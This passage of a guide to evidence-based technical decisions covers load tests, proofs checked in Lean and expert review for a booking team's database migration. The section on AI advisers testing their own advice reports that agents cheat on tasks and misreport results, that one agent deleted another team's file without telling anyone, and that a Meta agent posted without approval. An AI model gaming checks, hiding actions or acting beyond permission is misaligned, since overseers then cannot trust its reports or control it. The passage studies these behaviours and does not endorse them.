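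### How a load test compares with the vote

Under the earlier assumptions about independent advisers, the two-to-one vote for moving leaves a 30% chance that the current server will be enough. Suppose the team agrees on what counts as a pass, and a developer then spends a week on a load test, which sends artificial traffic at three times Saturday's level to a copy of the server.

The test is imperfect. Suppose an adequate server passes 90% of the time and an inadequate one still passes 20% of the time, perhaps because artificial customers behave more predictably than real ones.

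| | Test passes | Test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Server will be enough (30%) | 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% | 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% |
| Server will fall short (70%) | 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% |
| Total | 41% | 59% |
| Chance that the server will be enough, given this result | 27/41 = 66% | 3/59 = 5% |

A pass raises the chance that the server will be enough from 30% to 66%, so even one modest test can give stronger evidence than the vote. The vote multiplied the odds in favour of moving by 7/3, or about 2.3, while a pass multiplies the odds in favour of staying by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A fail is stronger evidence still, because it divides the odds in favour of staying by eight.

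A single pass would not outweigh three independent advisers who all recommended moving. It would raise the chance that the server will be enough from 7% to only 26%. But if the advisers shared half their answers, as in the earlier example, a pass would raise that chance from 24% to 59%.

The team does not know the true figures for its test, but it can try others in the same calculation. The result depends mostly on how often an inadequate server would pass. If an inadequate server passed 40% of the time instead of 20%, the team could be only 49% confident after a pass that its server was adequate. If the rate were 10%, that confidence would be 79%.

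Whether 66% is high enough to stay depends on the team's priorities. It may satisfy a team that can rent a larger server within an hour, but a team that would lose its biggest customer after one bad Saturday may want more evidence first.

### How a badly chosen workload spoils the test

Suppose the load test's workload (the traffic it sends) consists only of bookings, and the developer's script runs for twenty minutes between two runs of the hourly report. If the report causes most of the load, the test leaves out the main thing that could overwhelm the server. An inadequate server might then pass 80% of the time, and an adequate one 95%. A pass would raise the probability that the server is adequate from 30% to only 34%, but a team that did not know about the omission would believe it had risen to 66%. Repeating the script ten times would not help, because every run would leave out the report.

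The test can also be too easy if the copy holds too little data. A hundred bookings fit in memory, whereas the real server may have to search through years of records on disk. A workload can also be too harsh. If every artificial customer clicks "book" in the same second, most servers will fail, including good ones. If adequate servers pass such a test 20% of the time and inadequate ones 5%, a fail lowers the chance that the server is adequate only from 30% to 27%.

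A team can guard against most of this without expert help. It can record a real Saturday, including the background jobs, and replay the recording at three times the volume instead of inventing traffic. It can run the test at today's volume first. If the real server takes half a second to make a booking on a Saturday and the copy takes a twentieth of that, something is missing from the workload. It can then keep raising the volume until the copy fails. If the copy never fails, the script is probably not putting the intended load on it.

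Even a perfect load test covers only one of the claims. It cannot show how likely triple the traffic is.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

The quickest source is often *primary documentation*, meaning the maker's own manuals, release notes and price lists. A team can use it to check whether a feature exists, what limits the maker states and how long a version will receive security fixes, as long as the page describes the version the team would use. Documentation won't show how fast the feature will run on the team's own data, and a vendor has little reason to advertise a weakness.

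Measurements on the team's own data show what is happening now. For instance, PostgreSQL can log every query that takes longer than a chosen time, and a day of that log might reveal the hourly report. Measurements can't predict what will happen next year, but they give any forecast a better starting point.

The team can build a *prototype*, a small trial version, to find out whether a new database works with the existing code. For example, the team might copy the bookings table to a distributed database and run the booking code against it. Within a few days, it would probably find most of the features that behave differently and have a better idea of how long a full migration would take. But it would learn little about running the system for years, because nobody has to upgrade a prototype, pay for it at full size or fix it at night.

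*Fault injection* means breaking something on purpose to see what happens. The team could switch off one machine of the trial database while artificial bookings are arriving, then count the missing bookings. This tests the claim that the database survives losing a machine, much more directly than another page of explanation would. However, it covers only the faults that somebody thought to cause, and a specialist would think of more.

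In a *staged release*, the team sends a small share of real traffic to the new system and keeps the ability to switch back. It might start with one venue's bookings, then move to a tenth of all bookings, then half. Before each stage, it writes down the error rate or waiting time at which it will return to the old system. Because the traffic comes from real customers, the team doesn't have to invent a test workload. The early stages can reveal wrong results but not a lack of capacity, because one venue puts hardly any load on the new database. Even a successful release doesn't show that the company needed the new system.

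The team can apply the same idea to staying on its present server. It tracks how long queries wait during the busiest hour and starts the migration if the wait passes a limit it chose in advance. This works only if the warning leaves enough time to migrate. If the migration takes four months, the server must reach the limit at least four months before it fails, so the right limit depends on the growth forecast.

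Finally, companies and users publish accounts of what went wrong. These can prove that a failure is possible, and often suggest what to test. They cannot show how common it is, because people don't write reports when nothing goes wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, which it labels "Reports, not verified events". An AI classifier rated 3.4% of them as severe. That is a share of the reports, not of all the jobs people gave to agents. Likewise, ten accounts of failed database migrations would give the booking team things to check, but no way to estimate its own chance of failure.

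### Failures that a short test misses

Suppose the new database loses one booking in 10,000. A test with 1,000 bookings has a 90% chance of showing no loss (0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). The team would need about 30,000 bookings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss. As a rule of thumb, a test with *n* trials and no failures gives good evidence only against failure rates above about 3/*n*. The team also has to look for the loss, for example with the nightly comparison of payments and bookings.

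Other failures are certain to happen but may take months or years to appear. Log files slowly fill a disk, or a security certificate expires after a year. Backups may run every night for two years before anyone discovers that they can't be restored. A test that lasts an afternoon will miss all of these, but the team can sometimes expose these problems sooner by filling most of the disk, setting the test machine's clock ahead or restoring last night's backup to a spare server.

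The arithmetic for rare failures does not apply to security flaws, because attackers do not trigger them at random. An attacker who knows about a flaw can trigger it every time, even if ordinary users would trigger it only once in a billion bookings. A million normal bookings are therefore almost no evidence that a system is secure. For code that handles logins, payments, secrets or input from strangers, Osmani (2026) recommends in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* that a person review the possible threats and that the team also run a security tool.

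### Relying on a proof that nobody on the team can follow

Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a mathematical proof covers every case. When a computer has checked the proof, people can have excellent grounds for relying on it even if they could never follow the reasoning. This is probably the strongest example of reasonable reliance on reasoning that people can't follow.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture on which hundreds of computer science papers had relied. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting of *n* switches takes 2ⁿ attempts, a number that doubles with each added switch. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this kind of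 growth. Both companies published proofs that Lean, a proof-checking program, can check.

The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* explains why nobody has to trust the author of a Lean proof. A small core of Lean, about two thousand lines long, re-checks the finished proof and rejects any step that does not follow, even if the AI system that wrote the proof is faulty.

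Lean cannot check whether the formal statement at the top of the file means what people think it does. Anthropic warns in its own documentation, quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". In OpenAI's case, Lean checked a somewhat slower running time than OpenAI announced in its paper. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, compared the formal statement with the intended result and found that it expresses that result correctly, with a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

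A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought an invalid result was more likely to come from a wrongly written statement than from a bug in Lean, the proof checker. A Lean statement can differ from the intended one in small ways. In an engineering example from zkSecurity, a researcher compared a Lean file with the original paper by hand and found an extra condition, which made no difference in practice. Checking a statement takes far less work than following a proof, and Anthropic kept its statement file short for this reason. Someone still has to understand Lean and the subject well enough to read the file.

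A correct statement may also be irrelevant to the decision. Szeider calculated that on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting. The theorem is a major mathematical advance, but it doesn't give anyone a faster program. Similarly, an adviser could be right that a distributed database can handle a million bookings a minute, but that doesn't matter if the booking team will never have more than a hundred.

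According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, people have already used tools like Lean to formally verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. A team can prefer verified components where they exist. But it cannot get a proof that the migration itself is right, because nobody could write "this company should move" as a formal statement.

A team can copy the way Lean users divide the work. Rute (2025) recommends "challenge files", which state a theorem and leave the proof blank, so that everyone knows what must be proved before anyone tries to prove it. In *Lean Eval*, a set of test problems, people write the trusted statements, the AI system supplies only the proofs, and a separate program decides whether each proof counts. For a load test, the team would set the workload and the pass mark, and an adviser would only help run the test.

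### When the adviser tests its own advice

An AI adviser with access to a spare server could write the load test, run it and give the team the result within an hour. This would save the developer most of a week, but the evidence would be weaker. If the adviser has no information about the hourly report, it will leave the report out of both its recommendation and the test, so the result will seem to support a mistaken recommendation.

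The adviser may also cheat by satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, which AI researchers call *reward hacking* (Efroni, 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*). Efroni notes that both people and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting it. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds the rates for the Claude models and for the two models that cheated most.

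The last column of the table applies these rates to the booking team's test, assuming that an agent reports a failed load test as a pass as often as it cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Chance that the server will be enough after a reported pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 62% |
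| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 53% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 37% |

Cheating at these rates hardly matters with the best models, and a workload that leaves out the report would do far more damage. But a reported pass from the worst models is almost worthless. These figures are rough because Gray Swan tested agents on tasks other than checking their own advice. The rate could also be higher than average when an honest run would fail, since an agent gains nothing by faking a pass otherwise.

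A team cannot rely on an agent's own account of whether it followed the rules. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In the institute's hacking tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop adds that the models did not acknowledge their cheating and, when users challenged them, said it was wrong less than half the time.

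A second agent may not be an independent check either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A team that wants a second agent's opinion should give it the written scenario and ask for a new test, without showing it the first agent's script or result.

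The adviser can still write much of the test script, but a person should choose the workload and the pass mark, start the run, and read the response times from the server's own monitoring page instead of the adviser's summary. They should also run the test once on a server that should be too small to pass. If the script reports a pass there too, it is faulty, whether by accident or design. Osmani asks developers who submit AI-written code to attach proof that it works and to describe its risks and the AI's part in writing it. He adds that if developers have not seen the code do the right thing themselves, it does not work.

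### Keeping score

Each test also produces evidence about the advisers, because the team wrote down their predictions beforehand. Large decisions rarely have a clear result, but the smaller claims behind them can often be checked. For example, an adviser may predict that a new index will bring a query below a tenth of a second, or that copying the bookings will take less than an hour. The team should record each prediction when the adviser makes it, since people tend to remember striking successes and failures. It should also include predictions from advice it rejected, where it can still observe the result.

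It helps to ask for a probability with each prediction. Forecasters grade such predictions with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one adviser gives ten predictions a 90% chance each, and seven come true. Its average score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25, the same as always saying 50%. A second adviser also gets seven right but gives each prediction a 70% chance. Its average is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21, which is better because its stated confidence matched how often it was right.

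A handful of cases proves little about an adviser's accuracy. Someone tossing a coin would get at least four out of five yes-or-no predictions right 19% of the time. By a standard statistical method, a score of four out of five is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 38% to 96%. With 16 out of 20, the range is still 58% to 92%. Even a long record is evidence only of how well the adviser answers similar questions.

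Model updates weaken the record further, because the team may no longer be using the system that the record describes. The maker's name is not a reliable substitute. Gray Swan published reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon six days apart, and one model cheated more than twice as often as the other. The older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more than either. The models may differ in more than age, so these figures do not measure the effect of an update, but a team would be unwise to assume that one model's record applies to another without checking.

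A team can check whether a new version of the adviser is as reliable as the old one by keeping about twenty old questions whose answers it now knows. It should ask each new version these questions in fresh conversations that do not mention the outcomes. The adviser must not be able to look up earlier conversations, or it may find the answers there. If the old version got 16 right and the new one gets 15, the difference is too small to mean anything. If the new one gets eight, the team should stop relying on the old version's record.

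### Where to keep the evidence

Software teams can record all this in an existing format, the *architecture decision record*. This is a short document, usually stored with the code, that sets out one decision, its context, the options considered, the reasons and the expected consequences. For the database decision, the booking team would add each adviser's name and version, the facts it received and what it predicted. The team would also record the load test's workload, pass mark and result, and the waiting time at which it will reopen the question.

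When teams change their minds, by convention they write a new record and mark the old one as superseded rather than rewriting it. This prevents anyone from quietly adjusting the original predictions to fit what happened.

Many teams never write such records. In *GADR*, da Silva and Gama (2026) name effort and uncertainty about what to include as the main obstacles. They built an AI tool that drafts records from meeting transcripts and tried it on five real meetings. Participants found the drafts clear and useful, and the tool captured most of the decisions experts had identified.

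One AI-drafted record, about an online game, called for "500 concurrent connections and 5000+ Daily Active Users". Nobody had mentioned those figures in the meeting, and the tool had taken them from another project's record. Someone who attended the meeting should check every number in an AI-drafted record before the team files it. If a traffic figure like these got into the booking team's record, the next person to run the load test might well use it as the target.

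## When is an expert needed, and how should the review be run?

Even if the booking server passes its load test, it has a 34% chance of being too small for next year. The team can accept that risk, run more tests or pay for an *expert review*, in which a person with demonstrated competence in the field assesses the decision. Most technical decisions do not need an expert review, and hiring a specialist before every choice of software library would keep a team from finishing much.

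### What calls for an expert

The clearest reason to bring in an expert is possible harm to people. If the software booked dialysis sessions instead of concert seats, an outage could injure someone. A leak of customers' home addresses can also harm people, even if it costs the company little.

A mistake matters most when the team cannot undo it, so the review should happen while an objection can still change the decision. For example, a team moving to a new server should get the review before it cancels the old one.

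Some problems, such as security flaws and backups that nobody can restore, may not show up in any test the team has time to run. A specialist has seen such problems on other systems and knows where to look.

The law or a contract may also require a qualified person to approve a design. The team then needs that approval, however good its AI advice is.

The last reason to bring in an expert is a disagreement that no practical test can settle. Suppose the three advisers predict the same load-test result but disagree about whether four people can keep a distributed database running at night. The only direct test is to run one for a year. The nearest substitute is the experience of someone who has watched several small teams try.

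Feeling unsure is not enough by itself. Novices are unsure about nearly everything in an unfamiliar field, including choices they could reverse by lunchtime.

### What is a review worth?

When the main risk is financial, a rough calculation helps the team decide whether to hire an expert. In this invented example, a team has chosen to keep its server, and there is a 34% chance that the choice is wrong. An expert charges $6,000, catches 70% of wrong choices and mistakenly objects to 10% of sound ones. Each mistaken objection costs the company $20,000 in delay and unnecessary work.

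The expert catches a real mistake in 23.8% of cases (0.34 × 0.7) and raises a false alarm in 6.6% (0.66 × 0.1).

| | If a mistake costs $200,000 | If a mistake costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes avoided (23.8% of the cost) | +$47,600 | +$2,380 |
| False alarms (6.6% of $20,000) | −$1,320 | −$1,320 |
| Fee | −$6,000 | −$6,000 |
| Net value of the review | +$40,280 | −$4,940 |

The review breaks even when a mistake would cost about $31,000. Whether it is worth the money also depends on how likely a mistake is. If a mistake would cost $200,000, the review no longer pays for itself once the chance of one falls below about 6%.

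The calculation assumes that the team follows the expert's advice and that correcting a mistake early costs nothing. If the team would go ahead whatever the expert said, it would waste the fee.

A choice that the expert approves still has a 15% chance of being wrong, because the expert approves a wrong choice in 10.2% of all cases and a sound one in 59.4%. If the expert objects, the chance that the choice is wrong rises from 34% before the review to 78%.

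### What happened at Amazon and Meta

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages in about a week. According to Amazon, one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says none involved AI-written code, and blames its own systems for letting one team's error spread further than it should have.

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents. According to that report, the reference disappeared before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon disputes this coverage, so both sides agree only on the single incident.

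The same caution applies to a rule that commentators often cite. The AI news site The Decoder repeated the Financial Times' report that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false. Roytburg also cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

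At Meta, also in March, an engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer on a company forum without the engineer's approval, and an employee acted on it. For almost two hours, staff could see company and user data they had no permission to view. The Information reported the incident from internal documents. A Meta spokesperson confirmed it and said nobody had mishandled user data.

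The Verge reported further comments from the spokesperson in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces as *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). The employee knew that the answer came from a bot, and it carried a disclaimer to that effect. The spokesperson said that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or "did other checks".

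The right expert is sometimes a colleague in another team, and neither company would have needed a $6,000 consultant. Someone who maintained the Amazon system might have recognised that the wiki page was out of date, and someone responsible for data access at Meta might have spotted the mistake in a few minutes. We cannot tell from two incidents how often AI advice causes such failures, but in both cases a person acted on wrong advice in a live system, where mistakes take effect at once.

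### What professions and practitioners require

Engineering professions had rules about relying on other people's work long before AI. In the United States, a licensed engineer must be in *responsible charge* of the work they sign. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics opinion from the National Society of Professional Engineers, quotes the society's definition of the term as "being actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design does not meet that definition.

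The opinion concerns an environmental engineer who used AI to draft a report and to generate plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against professional journals but gave the plans only a cursory review, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in them. The society's ethics board did not object to using AI for either job, but it found the engineer's handling of the plans unethical because the engineer had not kept responsible charge. It said that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work.

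An older case in the same opinion is closer to the booking team's position. An engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting users design any construction project by pointing and clicking, even if they had never designed a highway. The engineer then began offering design services with no experience in the area. The board found this unethical because technology must not replace engineering judgement. Even a far better product, such as one of today's AI advisers, would not have given the engineer the missing competence.

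These duties apply to licensed engineers, and most software developers have no licence. Where the duties apply, the engineer has to take part from the start rather than only review the work at the end. State boards have also had to address AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors issued its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2024) after receiving numerous questions from licence holders.

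British road structures need a separate check as well as a competent designer. Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates* traces the requirement to bridge failures around the world, after which the government required independent technical approval for nearly all road-related structures. The procedures in the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges (2002) include independent checking by a designated "Checker".

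Software practitioners also tend to want a human check, even where no law requires one. At a large software organisation, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026), in *A-SAW*, tested a workflow in which an AI agent drafts documents describing a system's design and people must approve every draft. Thirteen architects and engineers each spent about half an hour generating and correcting a document, then gave an interview. Eleven rejected using AI-written documents that no human had reviewed. Participants in the discussion that van Heesch and colleagues report likewise let AI write decision records but insisted on human judgement for the reasons behind the decisions.

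The 13 reviewers' results are more informative than such opinions, which do not prove that human review works. Nine reviewers found or suspected at least one error, and one draft described the wrong component entirely. The four who found nothing neither knew the feature nor had time to review it, and approval from reviewers in that position gives little assurance that a draft is correct.

Reviewers can also end up checking the details of a document instead of judging the decision. One participant used to ask whether a solution would work in production, but now checked "whether the arrow is correct". Klatt and colleagues studied documents that record a design, not the choice of one. A company deciding whether to migrate should therefore ask its expert about the migration rather than for comments on a document.

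### Should the expert see the AI's answer first?

Experts can be drawn towards an answer they have already seen. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts on average moved their estimates about halfway towards an AI system's, and time pressure seemed to strengthen the effect.

Starting from an AI's review can narrow a reviewer's search for faults. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs containing planted faults. Developers who began with a review by ChatGPT mostly commented on the lines it had mentioned. Together they covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 when developers began from scratch. Developers found a median of half the planted faults either way, but ChatGPT's reviews already listed 42% of them on average, so the developers who began with those reviews added very little. They also didn't save time.

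In a third condition, developers received a review that already listed every planted fault, and they kept nearly all of those findings in their own reviews. Reviewers therefore seem to pass on much of what they receive, which is fine if the review they receive is good. A newer model would presumably have given them a better starting review than ChatGPT did in 2024. The study recommends reading an automated review only after completing the manual one.

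However, experts who answer before seeing the AI's advice can benefit less from it when it is right. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI system's assessment from the start, and others saw it only after recording their own. On the findings with the clearest right answers, those who answered first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) but less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%).

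Radiologists who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's revised only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with it. The AI was more accurate than they were overall, so it must have been right in most of those disagreements. The study was small, and it found no significant difference in overall accuracy between showing the AI's diagnosis before and after the radiologists made their own.

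A larger trial also found no advantage in putting the expert first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first and 75% with conventional resources alone. The AI alone averaged higher than all three. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher on final diagnoses and next steps.

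So the evidence does not show that an expert who answers first makes better final decisions. It does suggest that the expert's view will be more independent, and this is what the booking team needs. It already has the AI's recommendation and is paying to find out whether that recommendation is wrong. To reduce the risk that the expert dismisses good advice, the review needs a further step in which they explain any disagreement:

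1. The expert receives the problem and the local facts, including last Saturday's load, the sales forecast, the size of the team, the list of background jobs and the load-test script with its result. They can also look at the server's logs.
2. The expert writes a short provisional view, says how confident they are and names anything they still need to know.
3. The expert then reads the AI's recommendation together with the prompt that produced it.
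4. The expert lists the points on which the two differ and says what would settle each one.

The expert should see the prompt too, because a database specialist may notice at a glance that it left out the hourly report. The team should also leave enough time for the review. If the hosting contract expires on Friday afternoon, an expert who starts that morning is more likely to accept the existing recommendation.

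The expert's view can also influence the AI's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the prompt told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's assessment. The AI's answer still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it was given that assessment, compared with 3% when it was not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this influence can improve or worsen the AI's advice. If the team wants a fresh AI opinion after the review, it should leave the expert's view out of the prompt.

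### What to ask, and whom

It is better to ask an expert what unstated assumptions a plan makes than whether it looks all right, because "yes" is the easiest answer to the second question. For example, a plan to keep the current server may assume that traffic will grow gradually, when the sales team is about to sign a customer who will double traffic overnight.

The expert should also describe how the plan is most likely to fail, what the team would notice first, and how long it would then have to act. For example, "Queries will start to wait during the hourly report, probably two months before customers notice" is more useful than "The database could become slow" because it gives the team something to monitor.

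Finally, the team should ask what would change the expert's advice. If the expert says, "I would move if you had somebody on call at night," the company can weigh the cost of night cover against the benefits of moving. An expert who approves the plan should still name its weakest part, because approval alone doesn't require examining the plan.

A novice can choose an expert largely by relevant past work, one of the kinds of evidence that Goldman describes. For the booking team, that means someone who has run PostgreSQL at similar traffic, ideally in a company with as few people. Someone who has run enormous databases for a bank may know much more about databases in general but less about what four developers can manage.

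The team should ask for a client whom the specialist advised not to migrate, then ask that client how the old system held up over the following year, because a list of successful migrations does not show whether the clients needed them. It also helps to agree at the outset that the specialist will not get the migration contract.

### Experts can be wrong where the AI is right

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and computing tools, got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

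The researchers had at first marked several more of the model's answers as wrong. When they looked again and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Each corrected solution matched the model's answer.

Always siding with the expert would therefore have meant rejecting correct answers from a very strong adviser. The researchers found the errors because they rechecked the disagreements instead of assuming that the specialists were right. This is another reason for the last step of the review, in which the expert says what would settle each difference. If the expert and the AI disagree about a calculation whose inputs are all on the page, the team should ask both to show their steps and then have someone check the step where they differ.

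The result applies less well to the decision as a whole, because each problem was precise and had one verifiable answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that in physics research someone has to choose a worthwhile question before there is a concrete calculation to do, and that human experts still have to guide current agents. Estimating how much memory a query will need resembles the problems in their collection, but deciding whether to migrate depends on facts that may not be written down anywhere.

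In one of the weaker results, Claude Opus 5.5 used initial data from a related research paper even though the prompt specified different data. Teams should watch for a similar mistake, in which an AI adviser answers for the typical company in published case studies instead of their own. A specialist who has the server's logs open has a good chance of noticing this.

### Busy reviewers and borrowed opinions

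A human reviewer may also approve nearly everything. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes "approval fatigue" on a team at Google, where developers facing a constant stream of small requests began to click "Approve" by reflex. The team now has AI summarize the risks in each change so that human reviewers can concentrate on what matters. This may save effort, but reviewers then see the AI's view first, which risks anchoring them to it.

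If the $6,000 expert in the earlier calculation catches only 10% of mistakes and never objects to a sound choice, a review with $200,000 at stake is worth just $800 after the fee. An approved choice still has a 32% chance of being wrong, only slightly lower than before the review, but the team believes the chance is 15%. A team gains more from one careful review of the decision that matters than from requiring an expert's signature on every decision.

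A consultant may also put the question to the same AI system and return its answer as their own. The team would then have paid $6,000 for another answer from an adviser it had already consulted. The NSPE opinion found no general professional duty to disclose AI use to a client unless the contract requires it, so the contract should require disclosure. Banning AI would be a mistake, since the doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did better with it. The team can instead ask the consultant to give the provisional view on a call, with the logs on screen, and to explain which parts of the logs support that view.

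Good specialists are scarce, and a small company may not find one in time. A short consultation can still be worthwhile. If a mistake would cost $200,000, a one-hour call that costs $300 and catches 30% of mistakes, with the same rate of false alarms, is worth about $18,800. That is nearly half the value of the full review for a twentieth of the price. The call is most useful if the team sends the facts beforehand and asks about the one claim it cannot test.

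### When is an AI reviewer the better buy?

When no specialist is available, the choice may be between a strong AI reviewer and a human who knows only a little more than the team. Chandra and colleagues note that their physics problems would take even experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer than a specialist. Similarly, an experienced web consultant who has never run a large database may add little to a leading model's review.

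The next table uses the same 34% chance of a mistake and $20,000 cost for a false alarm. The success rates are again invented.

| Reviewer | Catches | Wrongly objects to | Price | Value if a mistake costs $200,000 | Value if it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, full review | 70% | 10% | $6,000 | $40,300 | −$4,900 |
| Specialist, one-hour call | 30% | 10% | $300 | $18,800 | −$600 |
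| Weak human reviewer | 25% | 20% | $3,000 | $11,400 | −$4,800 |
| Strong AI with logs and job list | 50% | 10% | $20 | $32,700 | $400 |
| Strong AI with only the original prompt | 10% | 10% | $20 | $5,500 | −$1,000 |

With $200,000 at stake, the AI reviewer is a better buy than the weak human if it catches more than about 19% of mistakes. Its catch rate depends heavily on what the team gives it. A model that receives the same incomplete prompt as the first advisers will probably make the same errors. If it has access to the logs and the list of jobs, it might find the hourly report by itself. The logs may contain customers' names, so the team should first remove the names or get permission to share them. The NSPE opinion criticised the engineer in its case for uploading a client's information, apparently without consent.

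The reviewer's instructions also matter. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) finds that existing AI code reviewers comment too much on style and best practices, and too little on correctness and security. For the booking decision, the team could ask the reviewer to ignore how well the plan reads and look for reasons the server would fail next summer.

A team can also use an AI reviewer to screen a plan before hiring a specialist. Suppose the team hires the specialist only if the strong AI with the logs approves the plan, and that the specialist catches 70% of the mistakes the AI missed. With $200,000 at stake, the specialist still adds about $18,000. But a mistake must now cost about $49,000, up from about $31,000, for hiring the specialist to break even, because the AI has already caught half the mistakes. If the specialist tends to miss the same mistakes as the AI, the break-even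 cost is higher still.

These calculations apply only where the company is free to choose its reviewer and money is the main thing at risk. If the law requires a licensed engineer in responsible charge, an AI reviewer cannot replace that engineer, however many mistakes it catches. If an outage could injure patients, the company should pay for both reviews, and should not shorten the specialist's review because the AI has given its approval.
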